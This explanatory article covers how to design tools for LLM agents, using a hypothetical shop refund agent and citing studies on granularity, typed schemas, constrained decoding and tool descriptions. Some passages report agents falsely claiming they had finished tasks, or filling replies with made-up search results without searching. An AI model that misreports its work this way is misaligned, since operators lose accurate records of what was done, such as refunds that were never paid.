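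The terminal agent's performance may also depend on how well the model already knows the service. When Bechard and colleagues gave the agent official documentation, its score with Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose by 4.7 points on ERPNext, the least common of the platforms, and fell by 6.3 points on ServiceNow. Notes the agent wrote itself also helped most on ERPNext. The invented shop's interface would be even less familiar, because a private system has no public manuals or tutorials for a model to learn from. The terminal agent's results on well-known platforms may therefore be too optimistic a guide for the shop.

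### What deployed agents do

Companies have mostly chosen tight limits. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams, 16 of which had laid out the sequence of work in advance. In one system that prepares insurance approvals, for example, the agent always looks up the coverage, reviews the medical need and identifies risks, in that order. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with automated checks.

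In the survey, 68% of the systems took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviewed teams also described agents that could only read data, and programming interfaces that hid the details of the live system. One agent investigates faults and writes reports for engineers but cannot change anything.

These choices show what teams trusted, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of results. Pan and colleagues collected the data between April and November 2025, when the teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3. Many participants came from the researchers' own networks. The researchers studied systems that had reached users, so they could not tell whether abandoned projects had been less restricted.

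Shell commands make up 56.9% of the tool calls in SyFI's *TraceLab* (2026), even though both programming agents it covers, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have other tools. TraceLab began as a record of one University of Washington research group's everyday work with such agents and now contains 743,819 tool calls from 8,058 sessions by 52 users.

Most of the programs these commands run are simple ones for searching, reading and cutting up text. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab*, found that the version-control program Git made up only 3.6% of program runs for Claude and 5.9% for Codex. A few typed tools for files could replace much of the text handling, but the agent would lose the ability to combine programs. Claude's shell calls ran 5.6 programs each on average, so an agent with separate tools might need several turns to do what one command does.

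The same data suggest how hard it is to list a programmer's operations in advance. SyFI TraceLab publishes the names of 351 common programs and masks 693 others to protect privacy. The 351 named programs account for 99.04% of program runs. But a session contains about 160 runs, so a harness that allowed only those programs would block one or two runs per session on average. Some sessions would need none of the blocked programs, while others might depend on them.

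As Pan and colleagues point out, programming is also unusual because tests give fast feedback. An insurer's agent may get feedback only after an approval is late or money is gone, and the refund agent is in a similar position.

### A decision procedure for the refund agent

The evidence suggests deciding operation by operation. The shop could proceed like this:

1. **List what real requests need.** The shop goes through 200 recent requests and finds that the six tools cover 180 of them, or 90%. Of the other 20, 14 ask to redirect a parcel, and six need operations that hardly ever come up.
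2. **Check the fields as well as the operations.** `issue_refund` accepts three reasons, and none fits a customer who received the wrong item and has not yet sent it back. The shop adds that reason, since otherwise the agent would have the right tool and still fail.
3. **Fill the gaps that recur.** A `redirect_parcel` tool raises coverage to 97%. The last six requests go to an employee through `hand_to_employee`.
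4. **Treat reading and changing separately.** Questions about orders vary more than payments do, so one general query tool may serve better than many specific ones. The shop makes it read-only and confines it to the orders of the customer who is writing. Payments and address changes keep their own narrow tools.
5. **Compare the remaining gap with the cost of an error.** A shell would be worth adding only if the extra requests it completed were worth more than the damage it made possible.
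6. **Try the alternatives on the same requests.** In a test copy of the shop, the designer runs the typed tools, a general `api_call` and a shell, and compares completed requests, costs and unrequested changes.

The fifth step needs only rough figures. Suppose an employee's time costs €4 for each request the agent hands over. Three requests in 100 are outside the set, so a shell that handled all of them perfectly would save 12 cents per request on average. If the shell also allowed a €6,000 error, such as sending the customer list to a stranger, one such error in 50,000 requests would cancel the saving.

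Testing could hardly rule that out, because the shop would need about 150,000 independent test requests without such an error to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 50,000. Since the operation would save only 12 cents, it is simpler to leave it out.

The same shop might reasonably give a shell to a second agent, which answers its analysts' questions about sales. Those questions are hard to list in advance, and an analyst can check a surprising figure before acting on it. If the agent works in a sandbox with no connection to the live shop, on a copy of the sales data without customers' names, a bad command wastes little more than the time it takes to run it again.

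## Deciding how much each action should do

Once the shop knows which operations its refund agent needs, it has to divide them into tools. Granularity is the amount of work one action does. A fine-grained tool might look up one order. A coarser one might look up the order and check whether it qualifies for a refund, and a very coarse one might handle the whole refund. The agent can also combine small operations itself by writing a short program that calls several of them.

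Larger actions leave the model fewer decisions to make, but the agent then can't do anything that their code doesn't provide for.

### SWE-agent and the agent-computer interface

*SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "agent-computer interface" for the commands an agent can use and the form in which it receives the results. The paper argued that language models and people need different software. For example, a person can skip irrelevant output, but every line of it takes up room in a model's context and may distract the model.

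Their programming agent, SWE-agent, kept the shell but added commands for finding, viewing and editing files. Changing several lines with ordinary shell commands often means rewriting the whole file or writing an awkward replacement command, and the shell doesn't show the result. SWE-agent's `edit` command replaces a specified range of lines with new text, then displays the changed passage. A linter, which detects errors in code, checks each edit, and the command discards any that would break the file.

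With GPT-4 Turbo, SWE-agent solved 18.0% of 300 real bug reports. An agent with only a shell solved 11.0% with a worked demonstration in its prompt and 7.3% without one. The paper's headline gain of 10.7 percentage points is measured against the shell agent without a demonstration, although SWE-agent had one. The gain is 7.0 points when both agents have a demonstration and 9.0 when neither does.

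Yang and colleagues also changed one part of the interface at a time:

| Part | Version | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | `edit` with linter | 18.0% |
| | `edit` without linter | 15.0% |
| | Shell commands only | 10.3% |
| Searching | Short list of all matches | 18.0% |
| | Shell commands only | 15.7% |
| | One match at a time | 12.0% |
| Viewing | 100 lines at a time | 18.0% |
| | 30 lines at a time | 14.3% |
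| | Whole file | 12.7% |

A three-point difference is only nine bug reports and could be chance, but the loss from removing the editor is less likely to be. The search tool that showed one match at a time did worse than no search tool, because the agent tended to page through every match until it had used up its budget or its context.

Later models need less of this help. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) cites mini-SWE-agent, a program of about 100 lines that gives the model only bash and solves more than 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a related set of bug reports. Both the models and the tasks differ from those of 2024, so this result shows that a strong model can work without special commands, but it doesn't show that the commands have stopped helping.

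### From ten tools to one

*MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (Paschalides, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) tested granularity by offering the same functions in four ways. The finest version had eight to ten tools, one for each operation. The second had four, for checking status, acting, configuring and analysing. The third had one tool for reading and one for making changes, and the coarsest had a single tool that took the operation's name as an argument.

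One of the 81 tasks was to secure a house for the night by setting the living room to night mode, locking the doors, starting the cameras, checking a sensor, reviewing recent events and creating an alarm rule. This took eight calls with the most fine-grained tools and three with the four broader ones, because `set_room_mode` covers several device settings at once. It took five calls with the single tool, so reducing the number of tools does not always reduce the number of calls.

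| Tools | Tasks completed | Arguments correct | Runs without any tool call |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 42% | 20% | 10.2% |
| 4 | 49% | 40% | 10.7% |
| 2 | 42% | 38% | 14.6% |
| 1 | 36% | 26% | 28.2% |

These are averages over nine models small enough to run on local hardware, eight of which did best with four tools. With the single tool, the models often reported that they had finished the task when they had not called the tool.

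The rise in correct arguments is partly due to the scoring. When a model left out a call, Paschalides and colleagues counted all of that call's arguments as wrong, so a version that needs fewer calls gives a model fewer chances to lose points. The results may also not carry over to large models, because the single `api_call` tool did well with Claude on business platforms.

### Six designs with the same capabilities

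Like Shi and colleagues, Xu, Saghir and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Is in the Interface*, varied the form of an agent's actions while keeping its abilities much the same. The researchers, from Purdue University, Microsoft Research and the University of Chicago, built six designs for a programming agent:

- **Bash only:** the agent does everything through the shell.
- **Small tools:** the agent has bash and separate tools for searching, viewing part of a file, replacing text and creating a file.
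- **Search in ordinary language:** the agent has bash and a sub-agent that takes a description and looks for matching code with shell commands.
- **Python only:** the agent writes Python programs instead of calling tools.
- **Hypothesis tracker:** the agent has bash and a tool for recording possible causes of the bug.
- **Scratchpad:** the agent has bash and a tool for writing notes.

Three models attempted 65 bug reports ten times with each design, which makes 11,700 runs. For any one model, the success rate was similar across the designs. The designs differed more in consistency, which the researchers measured with pass^k, the probability that all of k attempts at the same task succeed. These are the figures for nine attempts:

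| Model | Bash only | Small tools | Python only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 0.020 | 0.094 | 0.002 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.266 | 0.280 | 0.249 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.252 | 0.283 | 0.252 |

The paper's headline figure is an improvement in consistency of up to 4.7 times with structured tools. It comes from Qwen3Coder-30B, the weakest of the three models, which rose from 0.020 to 0.094. Kimi K2.5 improved by 5% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 12%. On 65 bug reports, the gains are equivalent to about five reports for Qwen3Coder, one for Kimi and two for Claude.

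Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison for Qwen3Coder and Kimi with 30 attempts per report. Qwen3Coder's score rose from 0.027 to 0.087, a factor of 3.2, and Kimi's rose by 0.016. The benefit for the weaker model therefore looks real, but the size of the ratio is unstable because the starting score is so close to zero. On three other groups of programming tasks, pass^5 rose by 8 to 16 points for Qwen3Coder and by 0 to 4 points for Kimi.

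The likely reason is that the small tools prevent clumsy mistakes. With bash alone, Qwen3Coder made 3.11 errors per run in operating the computer, compared with 0.35 for Kimi and 0.54 for Claude. The small tools cut Qwen3Coder's broken edits from 1.64 to 0.19 per run and its malformed commands from 0.96 to 0.01. Kimi and Claude rarely made such errors with bash alone, so they had less to gain.

One kind of error became more common with Qwen3Coder, which used a wrong target, such as a file that did not exist, 0.97 times per run instead of 0.52. The researchers suspect this is because the tools report mistakes that the shell would not report. They did not test whether the drop in errors caused the gain in consistency.

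Searching in ordinary language helped the agents find more of the relevant code. Claude read 64% of the relevant files, up from 58%, but the relevant share of what it read fell from 92% to 82%. The final fixes were hardly more varied. The scratchpad and the hypothesis tracker changed little, because the models mostly used them to write down reasoning they would have produced anyway.

### Why small tools can cost more

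The small tools made Qwen3Coder cheaper to run and the two stronger models more expensive:

| Model | Operations per shell command | Steps, bash → small tools | Input tokens, bash → small tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Coder-30B | 1.15 | 64 → 43 | 980,000 → 662,000 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.40 | 56 → 59 | 950,000 → 1,141,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.50 | 74 → 80 | 2,140,000 → 2,576,000 |

Claude often combines several operations in one shell command, and separate tools split these up. Qwen3Coder already ran mostly one operation at a time, and separate tools saved it turns because it had fewer errors to repair.

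Extra turns are expensive because the harness sends the whole conversation back to the model each time. Suppose that a run starts with Q tokens of instructions, that actions and results add C tokens in total, and that these are spread evenly over T steps. The model then receives

T × Q + C × (T − 1)/2

input tokens. With Q = 2,000 and C = 30,000, a run of 60 steps uses 1,005,000 input tokens and a run of 40 steps uses 665,000, even though the agent does the same work in both. (Discounts for reused text make the difference in price smaller.)

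By this formula, the 5% and 8% increases in steps explain less than half of the 20% increases in tokens for Kimi and Claude. Longer tool definitions and results probably explain much of the rest.

The Python design had the opposite effect, because one program can do the work of several commands. Its headline result is 41.6% fewer steps and 56.3% fewer tokens than with bash. The average number of steps fell from 77 to 46 (40%) for Qwen3Coder, from 65 to 47 (28%) for Kimi and from 80 to 55 (31%) for Claude. The headline reduction in steps is therefore close to the result for Qwen3Coder, the weakest model, which also became less consistent when writing Python. A designer who wanted Qwen3Coder to be both cheap and dependable would do better with the small tools.

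### Code as an action

In ordinary tool calling, the model can request several independent calls in one turn, but a call that depends on an earlier result has to wait for the next turn. *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents* (2024) proposed CodeAct, a framework in which each action is a piece of Python code. The code can repeat a call in a loop, make it conditional, store a result for later, or use existing software packages. For most models, CodeAct performed comparably to or better than actions written as text or JSON. It raised success rates by up to 20 percentage points and needed up to 30% fewer actions.

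Anthropic's version, programmatic tool calling, applies this idea to a designer's own tools. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* gives the example of finding out which members of a team have exceeded their travel budget. It works as follows:

1. The designer uses a setting called `allowed_callers` to mark the tools that a script may call. Here they are tools for listing the team, fetching a person's expenses and looking up a budget.
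2. Anthropic's software turns each of these tools into a Python function.
3. The model writes a script that fetches the expenses of all 20 people, adds them up and compares them with the budgets.
4. The script runs in a sandbox. At each tool call it pauses while the harness runs the tool and returns the result to the script.
5. The model receives only what the script prints, which is the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent.

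With ordinary calls, more than 2,000 lines of expenses would enter the model's context, and the model would have to add them up itself. On complex research tasks, programmatic calling reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. Accuracy on one internal test rose slightly, from 25.6% to 28.5%. Anthropic expects less benefit for single calls, short lookups and tasks in which the model should reason about intermediate results.

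*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared scripts with ordinary JSON calls on 309 tasks. Eleven of 14 models did at least as well with scripts. The average over all 14 was slightly lower with scripts (77.0% compared with 78.6%) because three OpenAI models wrote line breaks incorrectly, which crashed their longer scripts. Scripts used more tokens than JSON calls for small jobs, but fewer once a task needed about 26 calls. They also handled very large batches better. When a task needed 100 calls at once, Claude Sonnet 5 always issued all of them with a script but never with JSON.

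However, the tools in this test only returned the arguments they received, so Patel and colleagues measured whether the models requested the right calls, not whether their scripts handled unexpected results. A model that writes a whole refund script in advance has to include code for orders that are missing or already refunded.

Scripts confined to approved tools may also do worse than a shell. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) found that, on office tasks, such scripts used fewer tokens than direct tool calls, with similar or slightly better results, but that agents with only a shell did better and cost less. It recommends scripts where security or compliance rules limit an agent to an approved set of tools, and a shell where the designer can isolate whatever the agent runs.

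### Giving programming agents only a code tool

Yang, Yu and Desell tested whether programming agents still need their usual tools if they can run code. They gave Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex a single tool, `execute_code`, which runs Python and bash and keeps variables between calls. They compared this setup with each agent's normal tools and with a version that had bash but no editing tools. The tasks were 93 computations and 100 bug fixes in existing projects, with three runs of each.

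Success rates differed by less than three percentage points, and none of these differences was statistically significant. The table compares the cost of the code tool with that of the cheaper alternative:

| Tasks | Agent | Change in cost | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computations | Claude Code | −24.6% | Yes |
| Computations | Codex | −6.7% | No |
| Bug fixes | Claude Code | +14.4% | No |
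| Bug fixes | Codex | −19.9% | Yes |

On the bug fixes, Claude Code had to write a script for every file change, whereas its normal editing tool needs only the old and new text. Its output grew by 40%. Much of the extra cost came from failed runs, and the difference in cost shrank to 4% on the 49 tasks that all three versions usually solved.

Codex saved money because it combined operations, making 17.1 tool calls per bug fix instead of 22.9. It also wrote scripts that printed less, so fewer very long results entered its context. The version with bash but no editing tools was the most expensive of the three for Codex on bug fixes, so removing tools was not enough to save money.

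Codex has no setting to disable its editing tool, so the only safeguard was a prompt instruction not to use it. The logs show that the model rarely used the tool, but they don't rule out equivalent edits through the shell.

In the small test by Alier Forment and colleagues, too, the effect on input tokens depended on the agent. Codex used far more of them with MCP than with a command line, while Claude Code used fewer.

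### How a script widens the action set

Like a shell, `execute_code` is a single tool that hardly restricts an agent. Programmatic calling is narrower, but it still lets the agent do more in one action than direct calls do. If the shop allowed scripts to call all its refund tools, the model could write this:

```python
for order_id in order_ids:
    order = find_order(order_id)
    issue_refund(order_id, order["total_cents"], "damaged")
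```

If the list has 300 order numbers, the script pays 300 refunds on a single decision by the model. The script skips the eligibility check, and the model sees none of the orders before it pays. A cap on the model's turns does not limit how many times the loop runs. The model can now make any of the 7,776 possible sequences of five calls in a single action.

The shop can keep the benefit and avoid most of this danger by letting scripts call only the tools that read data. Anthropic recommends programmatic calling for operations that are independent and for operations that are safe to repeat. Looking up an order is safe to repeat, but paying a refund is not, unless the tool prevents a second payment. The shop therefore allows scripts to call `find_order`, `read_policy` and `check_eligibility`, but not `issue_refund` or `notify_customer`.

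The sandbox matters as much as the list of tools. If the sandbox can connect to the shop's interface and contains the secret key, a script running in it can bypass the tools and use all 60 operations.

### The refund tools at two granularities

With the original small tools, a refund takes five calls. The shop could replace these tools with two larger ones:

- `review_refund` finds the order, applies the policy and returns the item, the price, the relevant clause and whether the order is eligible.
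- `pay_refund` pays the amount that the policy allows and emails the customer.

The eligibility check and the refund payment are separate actions so that the model can review the eligibility result for mistakes before any money moves. `pay_refund` calculates the amount itself, so the model can no longer refund €3,500 on a €35 kettle.

Suppose the instructions, definitions and customer's message take 2,000 tokens. The small tools return whole records, including 1,200 tokens for the order and 3,000 for the policy, but the agent needs only about 400 of the tokens they return. The table counts input tokens up to the agent's final reply, excluding the text of the calls and scripts. The last column shows how many of the 200 sample requests each design covers, with `redirect_parcel` included.

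| Design | Calls by the model | Tokens returned | Total input tokens | Requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small tools | 5 | 4,450 | 30,550 | 194 |
| Small tools, shorter results | 5 | 400 | 13,450 | 194 |
| One script for the lookups | 3 | 400 | 9,050 | 194 |
| Two merged tools | 2 | 400 | 6,700 | 176 |

Most of the saving comes from returning less data, which the shop can do without merging any actions. Merging saves another 6,750 tokens but leaves the agent unable to handle 18 more requests. Nine are from customers who ask about the policy without having an order, and the agent no longer has `read_policy`. Six are from customers who have to send a photo of the damage first, and the agent can't email them without paying the refund. Three are from customers who should get a partial refund, which `pay_refund` does not offer.

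At €3 per million input tokens, those 6,750 tokens cost about 2 cents per refund. At €4 for each request handed to an employee, the 18 requests add an average of 36 cents per request, so merging the tools to save tokens would be a mistake. Reliability is a better reason to merge them. At 98% accuracy per step, the model gets both choices right 96% of the time, compared with 90% for all five.

The shop can get most of both benefits by keeping `read_policy` and `notify_customer` alongside the merged tools. This restores 15 of the 18 requests, bringing the total to 191. The other three are partial refunds, which go to an employee.

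However, two tools can now email a customer, so the model has to choose between them. *CIPO* (2026), a study of when agents should use single calls or packaged procedures, found that the better choice varied from state to state and that two common training methods did not teach models to follow this pattern. The shop should therefore limit such overlaps and say in the description of `pay_refund` that it already sends the email. Otherwise, some customers will get two emails.

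## Writing typed interfaces for the actions

Once the shop has decided how much each tool does, it has to define what the model may send to each one. `pay_refund` calculates the amount itself, so it needs little more than an order number. The smaller `issue_refund` takes the amount from the model, and a misread argument costs money, so its interface needs more care.

### From free text to typed arguments

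The loosest refund tool has one argument, which accepts any text:

```json
{
  "name": "refund",
  "description": "Refunds an order. Describe the refund you want.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {"request": {"type": "string"}},
    "required": ["request"]
  }
}
```

For the broken kettle, the model might write "refund order 48213, about 35 euros, arrived broken". The code behind the tool then has to work out which order to refund, how much to pay and how to file the reason. If it guesses wrong, the shop pays the wrong amount and nobody receives an error.

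A typed version has a separate argument for each of these facts:

```json
{
  "name": "issue_refund",
  "description": "Pays money back for one order.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": {"type": "string", "pattern": "^R-[0-9]{6}$"},
      "amount_cents": {"type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 20000},
      "reason": {
        "type": "string",
        "enum": ["damaged", "not_delivered", "returned", "wrong_item"]
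      }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount_cents", "reason"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The pattern requires an R, a hyphen and six digits. The symbols ^ and $ make it match the whole value. Without them, JSON Schema would also accept longer text that contained an order number. The amount is in whole cents, so there is no confusion over whether a comma or a point marks the decimals, and the maximum is €200. The last line rejects arguments that the schema does not define, such as a `currency` that the code would ignore.

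This schema blocks the €3,500 refund on a €35 kettle, but it allows a €150 refund on the same kettle. It also allows the model to enter 35 for a €35 refund, which pays the customer 35 cents.

### A failed call and its repair

Suppose the model calls the typed tool with the customer's own words:

```json
{"order_id": "48213", "amount_cents": 3500, "reason": "arrived broken"}
```

The amount is valid and the other two arguments are not. The tool could return this result:

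```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "No refund was issued. order_id: '48213' is not an order number. Copy it exactly from the find_order result. reason: 'arrived broken' is not allowed. Use damaged, not_delivered, returned or wrong_item."
  }]
}
```

The first sentence shows that a retry will not pay the customer twice. The rest lists the faulty arguments and how to correct them. For the order number, the message points to `find_order` instead of describing the format, because a model given only the format might add a zero and refund R-048213, which could be another customer's order.

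The model can use an error message only if the harness passes it on. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error. Protocol errors indicate a broken request, such as a call to an unknown tool, and the harness may withhold them from the model. Tool execution errors, marked `isError: true`, indicate problems such as a value out of range, and the harness should pass them on so that the model can correct itself.

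Earlier wording of the Model Context Protocol left it unclear how to classify an error caused by an invalid argument. *Input validation errors as tool execution errors*, the proposal that settled the question, describes a case in which the model never saw the error. When a user gave a flight date without a year, Cursor, an AI code editor, typically filled in 2024. The booking tool rejected the date because it was in the past, and Cursor sent the same call three times.

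A model that gets no new information tends to repeat its mistake, so the harness needs to limit retries. When the refund agent reaches the limit, it should pass the request to an employee.

### Constrained decoding

Validation finds a bad call after the model has written it. Constrained decoding prevents the model from writing one. A language model produces text one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, from which the software calculates probabilities. Constrained decoding changes the scores before the choice:

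1. Before generation starts, the software compiles the schema into a finite-state machine, a map of the stages a valid text can be in and the tokens that may follow at each stage.
2. At each step, the software looks up the current stage to find the permitted tokens.
3. It sets the score of every other token to minus infinity, which gives that token a probability of zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, draws a token and moves to the next stage.

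If p(t) is the model's probability for a permitted token t, and Z is the sum of the probabilities of all permitted tokens, the new probability of t is p(t)/Z.

Suppose the model has just written `"reason": "` and that only three tokens have any probability. The token "arrived" has 0.5, "damaged" has 0.3 and "returned" has 0.2. No permitted reason begins with "arrived", so Z is 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5:

| Token | Before | After |
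|---|---|---|
| arrived | 0.5 | 0 |
| damaged | 0.3 | 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 |
| returned | 0.2 | 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 |

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this as a restriction of the action space at the level of tokens. If each token counts as an action, A is the whole vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in the Llama 3 models, and A(s) contains only the tokens that can continue a valid call. The result is well formed by construction. (The same mask can hide the names of whole tools.)

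The mask guarantees a valid answer but can distort the model's choice among valid answers, because the software checks each token without looking ahead. Suppose the model splits the words differently and gives "re" a probability of 0.6 and "damaged" 0.4. After "re", it would continue to "refused", which is not on the list, 90% of the time and to "returned" 10% of the time. Without the mask, the model would write "damaged" in 40% of cases and "returned" in 6%, so "damaged" makes up 87% of its valid answers. With the mask, "re" is still permitted because "returned" begins with it, and the software then forces the rest of the word, so the model writes "returned" in 60% of cases.

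A closed list without a fitting entry causes a similar problem. If a customer has changed their mind and still has the kettle, none of the four reasons is true. With validation, the model can try "changed_mind", receive an error and hand the request to an employee. With constrained decoding, a model that has started the call has to choose a false reason, and the shop's records will show a damaged kettle. The shop should either add an entry such as `other` or state in the description that requests with no fitting reason go to an employee.

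### Which checks remain necessary

Several providers offer constrained decoding as a setting. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, setting `strict: true` in a tool's definition ensures that the tool's name is always valid and the arguments match the schema. For example, a booking tool that expects a number of passengers receives 2, never "2" or "two". Anthropic concludes that the designer no longer needs to validate and retry calls.

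That is true only of rules the decoder supports. The cloud provider AWS names patterns and closed lists among the supported features of its structured outputs, but not minimum and maximum values. A decoder with these limits would enforce the format of `order_id` and the allowed values of `reason`, but not the €200 maximum. Anthropic's examples list each permitted number of passengers from 1 to 10, but listing all 20,000 amounts in cents up to €200 would be impractical.

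Other rules cannot go into a schema. JSON Schema can check that a string looks like a date, but not that the date is in the future. It can cap every refund at €200, but cannot compare a refund with the price of the order.

For the refund agent, the two methods work best together. Constrained decoding saves the turns the agent would otherwise spend repairing malformed calls. The tool's code then checks every argument, including those the decoder has already constrained, because another program might call the tool without constrained decoding.

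### When a schema for the reply blocks the tools

Companies often use constrained decoding for an agent's final reply as well, so that other software can read it. The shop might want each conversation to end with a JSON record of the order and the outcome. On some systems, constraining the final reply stops the agent from using its tools.

Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, noticed the problem in a commercial agent and tested seven models on tasks that required outside information, such as checking whether a company was legitimate. One was OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The other six were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: four Qwen models, GPT-OSS-20B and Nemotron 3 Super. Each model had five runs under each of three conditions:

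| Condition | Six open-weight models | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Tools, free reply | Tool calls in 100% of runs | Tool calls in 100% of runs |
| Tools, reply schema | Tool calls in 0% of runs | Tool calls in 100% of runs |
| No tools, reply schema | Valid replies in 80–100% of runs | Valid replies in 100% of runs |

The models could use tools or follow a schema, but the open-weight models could not do both at once. Li and colleagues traced the cause in SGLang, a program for running models. Qwen models begin a tool call with a tag that starts with an angle bracket, but the reply schema requires an opening brace, so SGLang gives the tag a probability of zero.

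This explains why none of the obvious fixes worked. Schemas with only one to three fields had the same effect as schemas with more than 20. Telling the model to use a tool changed nothing, and neither did a setting that makes tool calls compulsory. Fine-tuning on up to 6,000 examples also failed, because training changes the model's scores and the mask overrides them afterward.

The fault is hard to notice because the replies were still valid JSON. Some models returned empty lists, one filled a field with "Simulated Web Search Results", and others set `need_search` to true without searching. A refund agent with this fault could report that it had refunded the kettle without having issued the refund.

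Each condition had only five runs, but a change from every run to none in all six models is hard to attribute to chance, especially when a mechanism predicts it. Li and colleagues also suggest that models may prioritize the schema over the task. Their experiment cannot test this, since the mask would prevent a call whatever the model preferred. They examined the mask only for Qwen's format, so the mask is a less certain explanation for the other two open-weight models.

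They fix this by running the model twice. The model can first call tools without a reply schema, then writes its reply with the schema and the collected results but no tools. This raised the share of runs with tool calls from 0% to 100%, and every reply still matched its schema. The method requires an extra pass, in which the model has to read the tool results again.

The software that runs the model can also avoid the conflict, for instance with a grammar that permits either a tool call or a JSON reply at the start of each turn. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that its reply schemas and strict tools work together, and the combination caused no problems with GPT-5.4-mini. The conflict therefore seems to come from how particular software applies the schema, not from open weights themselves. A shop that runs its own model could also leave the reply free-form and have the agent submit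 the record as the argument of a tool, such as `log_outcome`. With either solution, the shop should compare the agent's reports with the log of actual calls.

### Correct form and correct meaning

A call can match its schema and still be wrong. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) separates three kinds of failure. Interface misuse is a call that breaks the schema. An execution failure is a valid call that cannot run, for example because a file does not exist. Semantic misuse is a valid call that does not help with the task.

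In a pilot study, they described the same tools in ordinary prose, as JSON Schemas, and as schemas with detailed error messages. They generated all the descriptions from one specification, so that the agent had the same information each time. The eight tasks involved finding faults in software from logs, measurements and settings. The agent had three, five, eight or twelve steps, and the researchers ran each combination with three random seeds. These are the averages per run:

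| | Prose | Schema | Schema and detailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interface misuse | 5.39 | 3.72 | 3.72 |
| Execution failures | 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic misuse | 0.93 | 3.03 | 3.03 |
| Tasks solved | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Schemas reduced malformed calls by 31%, but valid calls that were unhelpful (semantic misuse) more than tripled. The two kinds together rose slightly, from 6.32 to 6.75 per run. Part of the shift from malformed calls to semantic misuse is automatic, since only valid calls can count as semantic misuse. The agent was apparently no better at deciding what to do, and the schemas made more of its poor decisions executable.

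The pilot cannot show whether schemas help agents complete tasks. Its only model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters, is tiny by current standards and solved no tasks under any condition, so there were no differences in success rate to compare. The roughly 92 runs per condition also repeat the same eight tasks, so they contain much less information than 92 separate tasks would.

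The identical results for the two kinds of schema are also weak evidence against detailed error messages, because a model this small may be unable to use them. The pilot does support measuring the form and meaning of calls separately, since a team that counted only rejected calls would have recorded a success here.

### What the description has to add

A schema can require a whole number of cents without stating what the amount should include. If `find_order` returns a price that includes delivery and the shop refunds only the goods, the agent will refund too much through a valid call. The tool's description has to state rules like this.

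*SPRING-5* (Huang, 2026) measured how much such omissions hurt performance, using a benchmark of 20 tools and 344 tasks. Huang wrote two descriptions of each tool, one with a single deliberate defect and one that states the missing rule. The main model was GPT-5.6 Luna.

With the defective descriptions, 1,597 of 2,644 runs ended in a wrong answer. In 54% of these, the agent made a valid call, misunderstood the result and reported it, without receiving an error, refusing or retrying. Neither validation nor constrained decoding can catch this mistake. With the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol, the share was 50%, although that model solved the tasks for four of the 20 tools almost perfectly despite the defects.

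Huang's main measure, a cost index, is the number of tool calls divided by the number an ideal solver would need. A wrong answer counts as 25 calls. The index was between 13 and 14 with the defective descriptions and close to 1 with the good ones. Nearly all of the excess came from the penalty for wrong answers. On the 60 tasks that all the compared methods solved, the agent averaged just 1.43 calls with the defective descriptions, compared with 1.02 with the good ones.

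τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has an example similar to the refund agent's order number. In its retail tasks, the description of the order-lookup tool includes a warning that order numbers begin with "#". When Huang deleted the warning and its example, the cost rose from the ideal to 17.4 times that. Error messages also affect cost. Two tools in SPRING-5 differ only in whether a rejection includes a way to proceed, and their cost indices were 25.0 and 11.6.

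Huang also tested automatic methods of repairing the descriptions. The last column shows how much of the distance between the defective description's cost and the ideal each method recovered:

| Method | Evidence it uses | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| EasyTool | The existing definition | 1.0% |
| DRAFT | Its own test calls | 10.4% |
| Continuous revision | One run at a time | 12.9% |
| Single rewrite | All recorded runs at once | 32.9% |
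| Rewrite with marked answers | All runs, and which answers were right | 58.2% |

EasyTool failed because rewriting a definition cannot recover a rule that the definition never contained. The single rewrite did better than continuous revision mainly because it read more runs. When Huang gave both about the same number of runs (20 and 23), the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Even the method with marked answers did far worse than a description written by someone who knew the rule. The shop's programmers know what their code does, so they should write the descriptions themselves and use recorded runs to find what they forgot.

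A description can also contradict its schema. Huang examined 121 questions that both GPT-5.6 models got wrong in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a public test of tool calls. In 50 of them, the description recommended a value that the schema forbids. For example, the description of a music-search tool recommends "dontcare" for songs from any year, but the schema requires the year to be a whole number. The agent should have left the year out, but the description doesn't mention that option. The refund tool would have the same defect if its description recommended "full" for a full refund while `amount_cents` accepted only numbers.

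Improving one tool's description can lead an agent to confuse it with another tool. One automatic rewrite correctly explained that a document search required access rights, but the new wording resembled the description of a tool for checking access. In the four sets of runs, up to 3% of calls went to the wrong tool. This never happened with the hand-written descriptions. The shop should therefore test all its tools together after any change.

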